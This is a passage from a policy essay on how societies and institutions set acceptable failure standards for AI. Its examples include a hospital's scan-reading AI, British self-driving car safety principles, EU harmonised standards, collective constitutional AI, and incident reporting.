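Defenders of surveys can reply that ignoring the people exposed to the risk would be worse. Somebody will set the limit anyway, and it will reflect that person's values. Experts have many of the same weaknesses as the public. About a quarter of the security professionals could not name an acceptable risk of catastrophe, and the rest disagreed widely. Companies have a financial interest in where the limit is set.

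This is a convincing reason to ask people, but it doesn't make the fourth step sound. A regulator can learn from the British workshops that people want self-driving cars to be better than average and want independent checks. An eye clinic can learn that its patients value a second check more than a human decision. Surveys are much less reliable for choosing between a 1% limit and a 5% limit.

A hospital would probably get more useful answers by asking patients to choose between options and telling them the consequences of each. It could tell them that the AI alone misses 80 cancers a year, and that a specialist's second reading would cut this to 40 but cost £1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on shortening waiting times. Some patients would prefer the second reading and others the shorter waits, and the hospital would still have to choose one policy for all of them.

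## How people with different values can agree on a standard

The standards for acceptable failure often conflict when applied to the same system. The hospital's AI misses fewer cancers in total than human readers do, but it exceeds a 5% limit on missed cancers and can still be unfair to a minority. No argument has yet convinced everyone to accept one of these standards, and even contractualists disagree among themselves. The hospital still needs a policy, so people who disagree about what makes a failure acceptable need another way to agree on one.

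### Counting votes

The obvious way is to vote. Suppose a hospital committee has to decide how many cancers a year its scan reading may miss. The AI alone meets a lax limit of 100. To meet a middling limit of 70, the hospital would have to pay a specialist to read the minority's scans after the AI. To meet a strict limit of 40, the specialist would have to read everyone's. The three members of the committee grade the limits like this:

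| | Strict (40) | Middling (70) | Lax (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient representative | excellent | good | poor |
| Radiologist | poor | excellent | acceptable |
| Finance director | acceptable | poor | excellent |

The radiologist fears that reading every scan twice would take specialists away from patients who already have symptoms. The finance director would rather spend nothing. But a government grant pays for second readings only if every scan gets one, so the strict limit would cost the hospital less than the moderate one.

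If the committee votes on two limits at a time, strict beats middling by two votes to one, middling beats lax, and lax beats strict. Each limit loses to one of the others, so the result depends on the order of the votes. A chair who wants the lax limit can hold the vote between strict and middling first, then put the winner, strict, against lax.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, he looked for a method of combining people's rankings that meets five conditions:

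1. It works whatever rankings people have.
2. It always ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never in a circle.
3. If everybody prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
4. No one person's preferences always decide the result.
5. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options and at least two people, every voting method has to give up at least one of the five conditions. Some political scientists go further and conclude that the "will of the people" is an illusion.

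The circle cannot arise if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences. That is, the options can be put in a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the winner is then always the median voter's favourite. The finance director's preferences break this pattern because he likes both ends of the line better than the middle. Without the grant, he would rank the limits lax, middling, strict, and the middling limit would beat each of the others by two votes to one. There is some evidence that discussion can move people's preferences closer to this pattern, which is one reason to deliberate before voting. But if the committee also has to decide who gets a second reading and how much to publish, the options no longer lie along one line and circles can easily return.

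Another solution is to use the grades instead of the rankings. The middling limit wins because its median grade is "good", while the others' median grade is "acceptable". With an odd number of voters, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are reworded for grades. It requires the members to mean roughly the same thing by "good" and to grade honestly. If the patient representative called the middling limit "poor", it would drop to last place.

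Even when majority preferences don't form a cycle, a vote can be unfair, because a majority can make itself safer at a minority's expense. Several philosophers and lawyers have therefore looked for agreements that all sides have reason to accept.

### Overlapping consensus

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, assumes that people in a free society will always hold different religious and moral doctrines, and that a government could make them share one only by oppression. They might still agree on principles of justice for their main institutions, because people can reach the same conclusion from different premises. In Rawls's example, one citizen supports basic liberties because her religion teaches toleration, and another because he follows the moral philosophy of Kant or Mill. A third has no wider doctrine in mind and thinks the political values involved normally outweigh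 any others.

Rawls distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it is useful. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both thought that rulers should suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it became strong enough. The test is whether each party would still support the principles if it gained power over the others. If an AI company keeps to a safety limit only while its rivals do, the agreement is a *modus vivendi*.

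Supporters of cost-benefit analysis may find it hard to join an overlapping consensus. Rawls doubted whether utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, could reliably support equal liberties, because restricting some people's liberties might raise the total. Similarly, someone who cares only about the total number of missed cancers might protect the minority only while doing so kept that number down.

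*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies Rawls's idea to AI. It argues that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can regard as fair, rather than try to identify the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even if someone found the true theory, many reasonable people would remain unconvinced, and building powerful AI around it would impose it on them.

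Human rights are his main candidate for a worldwide overlapping consensus, since people defend them on religious, contractual and welfare grounds, and in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid harming people, and give little guidance on what else an AI should do. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. Human rights are also mainly about how states treat individuals, so somebody would have to work out what they require of an AI.

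Published principles for AI already seem to show some agreement. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents that found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but the documents differed a good deal on what these words meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in them. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that such a consensus has real value only if it comes from deep and inclusive discussion, partly because people have a right to influence these matters and nobody has a monopoly on the truth.

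Gabriel also considers what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", Rawls's device for making a choice fair by imagining that people don't know who they will be. They would probably want AI to be safe, and might want it to benefit the worst-off most. This doesn't settle the dispute between totals and fairness in the case of the scans. A person who didn't know whether she belonged to the minority would have a 0.08% chance of a missed cancer with the AI and 0.10% with human readers, so on average she would be better off with the AI. If she looked instead at the worst position she might end up in, she would choose the human readers, because the minority's chance of a missed cancer is 0.20% with the AI and 0.10% with human readers.

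### Incompletely theorised agreements

People who can't agree on principles may still agree on a particular case. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept a result and a modest explanation for it without settling the deeper reasons. For example, people who want to protect endangered species for nature's sake can support the same law as people who want to protect them because a rare plant might yield a medicine. Rawls was more interested in the reverse, where people agree on abstract principles but disagree about particular cases.

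His best example is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had the evidence to set them in detail. The commission gave up on a general theory and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had given.

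Using the human error rate as a standard for AI is a similar compromise. People who care about total harm, fair treatment or caution can all accept "no worse than now" without agreeing on why. Both compromises can also preserve past mistakes. Sunstein admits that the commission may have built past ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines, and a hospital that adopts its human readers' error rate as the limit accepts whatever mistakes they were making.

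Sunstein thinks such agreements let busy people decide cases and show respect for each other's deepest beliefs. They also make defeat easier to bear, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". A patients' group that loses an argument over one AI system can argue from the same principles when the hospital buys another.

People can also agree on a general phrase while disagreeing about what it requires. Sunstein notes that legislators have often managed to set up regulatory agencies only by agreeing on words like "feasible" and "reasonable", which leave the details to people who took no part in the agreement. The EU AI Act's requirement that residual risk be "judged to be acceptable" similarly made the law easier to pass, but left the argument over acceptable risk to the companies and officials who have to apply it.

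AI policy researchers were divided between those worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about much more powerful future systems. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends that they use incompletely theorised agreements, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, both groups could support rules against AI-generated disinformation, the first to protect today's public debate and the second so that society can think clearly about later dangers. Stix and Maas say this approach suits urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute can't be resolved soon.

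Stix and Maas also point out drawbacks to such agreements. An agreement can break down suddenly because the parties haven't explored its limits. Settling early can also cut short a discussion that might have produced a better policy. And if the parties agree only that developers should "ensure responsible AI", they stop arguing about principles without getting a usable rule. They therefore want agreements on concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests.

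### Accountability for reasonableness

Health services have long had to decide whom not to treat. Some people would pay for expensive last-chance treatments, and others would save the money for treatments that work better. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* recounts how the philosopher Norman Daniels came to think that any theory of justice is too general to resolve such disputes. He and James Sabin therefore asked what would make a decision legitimate, so that even the people who lose out could accept the authority of whoever made it.

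Their answer, "accountability for reasonableness", dates from a 1997 article on how health insurers limit care, according to *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*. It rests on the premise that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. The process has four conditions, which would apply to the hospital like this:

1. **Public reasons.** The hospital publishes its decision about the AI and the reasons for it, including the miss rate for each group.
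2. **Relevant reasons.** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people can agree are relevant. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, describes fair-minded people as those who seek terms of cooperation they can justify to each other.
3. **Appeal.** Patients and staff can challenge the decision, and the hospital can change it in response.
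4. **Enforcement.** The hospital or a public regulator makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

AI developers have made some progress on the publicity condition, since many now publish safety frameworks. But a member of the public who objects to the level of risk that a framework permits generally has no way to appeal.

The relevance condition is probably the weakest, because it can bring back the dispute the process was supposed to avoid. A manager thinks the cost of a second reading is obviously relevant, but a patient may think money should have no part in deciding whether to look for her cancer. Somebody has to settle this, and the result can depend on who it is. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* evaluated a Canadian programme for shortening waiting times and found that it only partly met the condition. The programme had involved many experts and other interested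 parties but not the public, so nobody could tell whether the public would have chosen the same reasons. Van Lier and colleagues risk the same problem with autonomous robots. They propose that a group of specialists, regulators, ethicists and "other stakeholders" judge the remaining risk, but they choose its members mainly for their expertise.

### A negotiation over the scans

Suppose a hospital manager, a patients' group and a regulator have to agree on how to use the AI, and no grant is available. The AI misses 20 of the 100 cancers in the minority group and 60 of the 900 cancers in other patients. For £10 a scan, a specialist can read scans after the AI and find half of the cancers it missed in either group. The parties agree that the group with the higher miss rate will get a second reading, the hospital will publish its error rates for each group, and they will review the arrangement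 every year.

The second reading costs £100,000 for the minority's 10,000 scans and finds 10 more cancers. Each party has its own reason to accept it:

- **The manager** wants good value. Each extra cancer found costs £10,000, and the hospital values finding one at £20,000. Second readings for everyone else would cost £30,000 per cancer found, so he would refuse those.
- **The patients' group** wants no group to be worse off than it was with human readers. They missed 10 of the minority's cancers, and the AI and the specialist together also miss 10.
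- **The regulator** wants a miss rate of at most 10% in every group. The minority's is now exactly 10%, and everyone else's is just under 7%.

The manager and the patients' group both like the yearly review, but for partly opposite reasons. The manager hopes to drop the second reading when it stops being good value, while the patients' group hopes to see the second reading extended.

Some parts of the agreement are firmer than others by Rawls's test. If the regulator lost its powers, the manager would still pay for the second reading, because it is worth the money by his own standard. But he might well stop publishing the error rates, so that part of the agreement is closer to a truce.

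Now suppose the specialist raises her fee to £25. Each extra cancer found then costs £25,000, and the manager wants to stop. The other two can't agree to that, because the minority's misses would go back up to 20. Nothing about the patients or the AI has changed, but the parties now have to argue about money and fairness, which their agreement had let them avoid. They could have set a maximum price in advance, but then they would have had to argue about it at the start.

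An improvement in the AI can also cause trouble. Suppose instead that the fee stays at £10 and an update cuts the AI's misses in the minority from 20 to 6. Everyone else now has the higher miss rate, so the rule as written requires second readings for their 90,000 scans, at a cost of £900,000. None of the three parties wanted this, since the manager finds it too expensive and the other two are already satisfied with the AI alone. They can change the rule at the next review, but a patient from the majority could fairly object that the hospital had promised a second reading to whichever group was doing worse. The parties have no shared answer to her because they never agreed on what the rule was for.

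They also need to agree on what counts as evidence. Rawls considered an agreement on principles worthless without shared rules for judging whether people are following them. If the specialist and the AI together miss 13 of the minority's 100 cancers next year, the patients' group will say that the hospital has broken the 10% limit. The manager will reply that a system with a true miss rate of 10% would, by chance, miss 13 or more in about one year in five. Both are right, so the parties should decide beforehand how many years of results to combine and how large an excess requires action.

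### Whether a fair procedure makes a bad standard acceptable

Suppose the hospital meets all four of Daniels and Sabin's conditions and still decides to use the AI alone, which doubles the minority's risk of a missed cancer. It has published its reasons, fair-minded people have agreed that they are relevant, and an independent panel has heard and rejected the minority's appeal.

*From General Principles to Procedural Values* distinguishes a right decision from a legitimate one, meaning that somebody with the proper authority made it in a proper way. People can accept a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate after a fair trial even if they think the defendant did it. Similarly, the minority might have reason to go along with the hospital's decision for now while campaigning against it, even if they have no reason to think it right.

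A fair procedure has value because people who disagree still have to live under some standard, and one they could challenge is better than one a company chose in private. But a fair procedure doesn't make the extra missed cancers fair. If a fair trial convicts an innocent man, the court should still release him once the mistake comes to light. Similarly, if the hospital learns that it could protect the minority for £100,000, it should reconsider, even if it followed the process. Whole societies can make such mistakes too. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present morality.

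A fair procedure therefore justifies a standard best when people can correct the standard later and when those who bear the risk were able to take part. Both conditions are hard to meet for the largest risks from AI. A country could follow a fair procedure and still approve a system that endangers people in other countries, who had no vote and no way to appeal. And if the system caused human extinction, the people who had argued against it would die too, and no one could correct the standard.

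## Who sets the standards and by what procedure

The routes by which AI standards come into force differ a good deal in who can take part and how easily somebody can correct the result:

| Route | Who takes part | Who decides | How binding the result is | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical committee | Experts, many of them from companies | National standards bodies | Voluntary, though following it can bring a legal advantage | A new edition |
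| Regulator that consults | Anyone who responds | A minister or agency, sometimes with parliament's approval | Law or official guidance | Another consultation |
| Citizens' panel | Members of the public, usually a sample | Whoever commissioned the panel | Usually advisory | Another panel, if somebody pays for it |
| Court | The two sides and their expert witnesses | Judges, sometimes with a jury | Binding on the two sides, and often a precedent | An appeal, a later case or a new law |
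| Voluntary accord | The companies and governments that sign | The same companies and governments | A public promise | The signatories renegotiate or leave |

### The British standard for self-driving cars

Britain has spent years deciding how safe a self-driving car must be, and has published much of the argument. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted on three possible standards before reporting in 2022: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer overall than the average driver. According to the government's 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, everyone who responded wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest. The Law Commissions recommended leaving the choice to a minister.

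Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels "safely" if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard". In judging this, the transport secretary must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles. The secretary must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety on the statement, which takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it.

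The Department for Transport began with a call for evidence, which ran from 10 June to 1 September 2025 and drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. The department's summary of the responses, also titled *Automated vehicles*, shows that insurers, trade bodies, vehicle operators and developers sent 27 of the 65, and safety and road-user groups sent 11. No disability group responded, although one respondent argued that disabled people should help design the services from the start. The department had not yet drafted any principles, and APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, complained that this made it hard to say anything useful.

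Respondents disagreed about how high to set the standard. Some thought matching careful and competent drivers was too low a standard, and suggested that the government accepted the current number of deaths. Others thought it was realistic. Several wanted Britain to add nothing to the United Nations rules. Critics thought the plan relied too much on manufacturers' own safety cases and compared it unfavourably with the regulation of medicines.

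The government published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
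9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the places where they operate.

Respondents had got some of what they asked for:

| Request | Result in the draft |
|---|---|
| A fairness principle, which 85% of the 59 who answered wanted | Cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users" |
| A standard above careful and competent | Careful and competent is the minimum |
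| A numerical target | None |
| A principle on cyber security | None, because other vehicle rules will cover it |
| A principle on explainability, so that people can find out why a car acted as it did | None, for the same reason |
| Compulsory reporting of near misses | Not settled, because the monitoring rules are still to come |

The government also left out seat belts, passengers' wellbeing, software updates and the sharing of lessons from incidents, because it expected licences and other rules to deal with them. Besides the shortage of data, it set no numerical target because nobody can count a car's crashes until people use it, so a crash target would not help a minister decide whether to authorise a new model.

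Most of these omissions are reasonable, because detailed rules on software updates or hacking fit badly into a list of ten principles. The omission of explainability is more worrying, because somebody injured by a car will want to know why it hit them. The consultation refers readers to a separate document on cyber security but names none for explainability.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. CIHT, a professional body for people who plan and run roads, opposed the proposed standard and wanted a significant reduction in deaths and serious injuries. It also pointed out that a car can be safe by itself and still make the roads worse by adding traffic. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from ITS UK, a transport technology body with more than 200 members,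 supported the draft but asked for clear definitions and objective metrics. The draft is probably too vague, since an industry body wants more measurable rules than the regulator has proposed.

In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the transport minister Simon Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that it would receive the final statement in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation. The government expects the rest of the framework to be in place in the second half of that year.

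Passengers may be riding in driverless cars before then. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that companies hoped to launch services in the city by the end of 2026. The government issues permits for these services, but Transport for London, the city's transport authority, must consent. Two government agencies have already written a list of driving behaviours for assessing vehicles in commercial pilots, so officials may apply a version of the standard before Parliament votes on it.

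The committee wants the government to give Transport for London the licensing power. It was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's roads. Some doubt is fair, since Waymo's results vary even between American cities, but collecting evidence in London requires some cars to drive there.

The journalist Christian Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic about driverless cars, welcomed the committee's work. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) complained that national government had held no informed discussion of what the cars would mean. The complaint is unfair to the work on the safety standard, which has involved several rounds of consultation. It applies better to the government's approach to jobs and congestion, which the ten principles do not cover.

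### How the EU leaves acceptable risk to committees

The EU's legislators required that the remaining risk of a high-risk AI system "is judged to be acceptable", and left the details to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, write these at the European Commission's request. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, and experts from these countries draft the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the task as translating legal requirements into technical specifications.

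Harmonised standards are voluntary. But once the Commission has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Authorities then assume the company meets the corresponding parts of the law unless somebody shows otherwise. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show all of this itself, so most will probably follow the standards.

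CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) would require companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A company would need a policy for choosing its criteria, and would have to judge each remaining risk and then all of them together. It would also have to consider the "state of the art", or current good practice.

The legislators have therefore passed the decision to the Commission, the Commission to a committee, and the committee to the company that sells the system. One maker of a scan-reading system could set its limit at missing 10% of cancers and another at 5%, and both might conform to the standard if they justified their limits properly. An authority could still challenge the first maker, but it would have no official figure to enforce. In Britain, by contrast, an elected minister chooses the standard and Parliament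 votes on it.

The standards are also late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 and then August 2025, and the committees missed both. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The others are still in development. iTeh Standards' catalogue page *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date for the risk-management standard. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and refers their developers to the Code of Practice.

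Critics object that engineers and companies end up making value choices that belong to the public. Even decisions that look technical can involve such choices. A committee choosing a test for scan readers would have to decide whether to report one miss rate for all patients or a separate rate for each group, and a single rate could hide a minority's higher risk. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Companies can pay staff to attend years of meetings, which a patients' group can rarely afford.

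Outsiders can comment on the drafts. Germany's standards body, DIN, held a public enquiry on the risk-management draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026), which offers copies from €173.40. But comments may arrive too late to change the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, as an exceptional measure to save time, the two organisations can skip the final vote if the national bodies support a draft at the enquiry stage, and deal with any comments in the next edition. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

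Defenders of the committees reply that legislators know too little about AI and work too slowly to write the details. They are right about the lack of knowledge, since few members of the European Parliament could specify how to test a scan reader on images from an unfamiliar scanner. A law that specified such a test would also soon be out of date.

The argument that standards can be written faster than laws now looks weak. The AI Act took about 39 months from the Commission's proposal to publication. If the risk-management standard appears in March 2027, it will have taken about 46 months from the Commission's request, and it will not set any acceptable level of risk. The committee could still revise its standard more easily than the EU could amend the law, which matters for testing methods. But knowledge of testing does not qualify anyone to decide how many missed cancers patients should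 tolerate. Levy and Perl's scheme, in which a public authority chooses the acceptable level of risk, would suit the EU better.

### Courts

Courts can reject an industry's own idea of good practice. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio, so neither crew heard the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A company that follows the state of the art could lose a case by the same reasoning.

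Judges can also widen access to standards that other bodies write. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that two non-profit groups were entitled to free access to harmonised standards on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law and citizens may need to read them.

Courts have serious limits as a way of setting standards for AI. They act only after someone has been harmed and sues. A patient whose cancer an AI missed may never learn that an AI read her scan, and she would struggle to prove that a human would have done better. Courts also rely on the evidence that the two sides choose to present, and they usually don't hear from the people who would have to pay for an extra precaution or go without the service because of it.

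### Constitutions drafted with public input

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written account of how the model should behave. The company's staff wrote the first version. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried drafting one from public input instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

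About 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the population by age, sex, income and region, used an online platform called Polis to vote on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers looked for statements that both groups supported.

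To find such statements, Polis multiplies the share of each group that agrees, with a small correction for statements that have few votes. Suppose that 900 people belong to one group and 100 to the other:

| | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | All participants | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Statement B | 100% | 40% | 94% | 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40 |

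A simple vote would rank B first, but Polis ranks A far higher because most of the small group rejects B. This method protects minorities better, as long as their opinions are distinct enough for the software to identify them as a group. But it also leaves out the most divisive questions, which are often the ones that most need an answer.

The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The researchers trained one small model on each set of principles. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. In one test, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions.

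The exercise shows that a company can train a usable model on principles from the public. But it gave the public rather little power, because Anthropic's researchers screened the statements, rewrote them as instructions and decided what to do with the result. The company later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The participants chose how a model should behave but did not say how often it could acceptably fail to do so.

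OpenAI tried something similar in *Collective alignment* (2025). It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers, compared their judgements with its own rules for its models, and changed some of the rules where the two differed. Again, the company decided which changes to make. Anthropic went back to writing the text itself for the longer constitution in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), with comments from outside experts. A panel would have more influence if a company promised in advance to adopt its conclusions or publish reasons for refusing.

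### The 2026 accords and proposals

In the autumn of 2026, governments and AI companies tried to agree on limits directly. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary, and "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI. The White House said six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

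Outside auditors would be better than companies only checking themselves, but how much they achieve will depend on the minimum standards. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its internal controls, the procedures for managing its own conduct, without asking whether the company accepted too much risk.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two leading countries, the Call can do little to reassure a company that its rivals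 will be equally careful.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something more specific on 30 November. AI companies would agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text:

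perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of words in a test passage and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Kaplan's objections seem strong. Any limit on ability would also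 need an argument about how much harm a model at the limit could do, since perplexity does not measure harm.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for legislation that includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

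Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can benefit even from strict rules, because smaller rivals find them harder to afford. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million could not pay. Trump has objected to strong rules more generally. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he also said that AI's "bad elements" need careful management.

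It is reasonable to suspect regulatory capture whenever a company proposes rules for its own industry, but that suspicion does not show that the rules are bad. Amodei's plan covers companies with the most advanced models, so most start-ups would be exempt, and a power to block risky training could hurt Anthropic as much as anyone. A better test is whether a rule would still make sense if the company's critics had proposed it, and outside testing clearly would. The details need more care, because a company that helped choose the tests could choose ones that suited its own models. Rejecting regulation would not reduce the companies' influence, since they would continue to set their own limits.

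### Changing a standard after an incident

A single failure is not necessarily a reason to change a standard. A hospital that has accepted 80 missed cancers a year should expect to hear about some of them, and would be inconsistent if it withdrew the AI after the first newspaper story about one. An incident is a good reason to change the standard if it reveals a kind of failure that nobody had considered, or if failures are more frequent than people had agreed to accept. Somebody has to collect reports of failures to recognise either case.

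The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems must generally report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if somebody may have died.

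Reporting incidents one by one suits a crash better than a missed tumour. The hospital may not learn of a missed cancer until the patient falls ill a year later, possibly at a different hospital. Somebody therefore has to compare the AI's old answers with later diagnoses. Even then, a running count would be more useful than 80 separate reports a year. The hospital should expect about 20 misses every three months. It would see 30 or more by chance only about 2% of the time, so a count that high would be a good reason to look for a new fault, such as a bad update.

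Reports also have to be complete. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits and said the company had at first shown officials video that ended before the dragging. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road-safety regulator for incomplete crash reports. Regulators could have treated the first collision as mostly the other driver's fault, but the dragging showed that the car could start moving with a person underneath it, which Cruise had to correct in every car.

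Near misses can reveal faults before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a fault causes an average of one crash and 100 near misses a year across a fleet. If the events are independent, it takes about three years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, but only 11 days for a near miss. This is a strong argument for the compulsory reporting that many respondents to the British call for evidence wanted. Some companies replied that near misses were neither useful nor practical as a measure of safety, and another respondent noted that nobody has comparable figures for human drivers.

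These objections are good reasons not to rank companies by their near misses, because the most careful company might report the most near misses. They are weaker reasons not to use the reports to find faults, which requires no comparison with humans. The regulator would still have to define a near miss, since one company might count every hard stop and another only a swerve that narrowly avoided a child.

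People are also more willing to report mistakes if they will not be punished. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and the FAA waives some penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations. Many respondents in Britain similarly supported investigations that look for causes without assigning blame, and the 2024 Act provides for them. An AI company may need more pressure to report than a pilot, because it can lose customers by reporting honestly. Penalizing companies that hide incidents and protecting employees who report them would probably work better than leniency alone.

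Somebody must then have the power and duty to act on the reports' findings. In Britain, a regulator can impose sanctions between the transport secretary's yearly reports. In the EU, the Commission can withdraw its recognition of a defective harmonised standard, but a replacement could take years. Companies can change their own rules within days, as Anthropic did when it switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations. They can relax those rules just as quickly, and would not need anyone's permission under the present accords.
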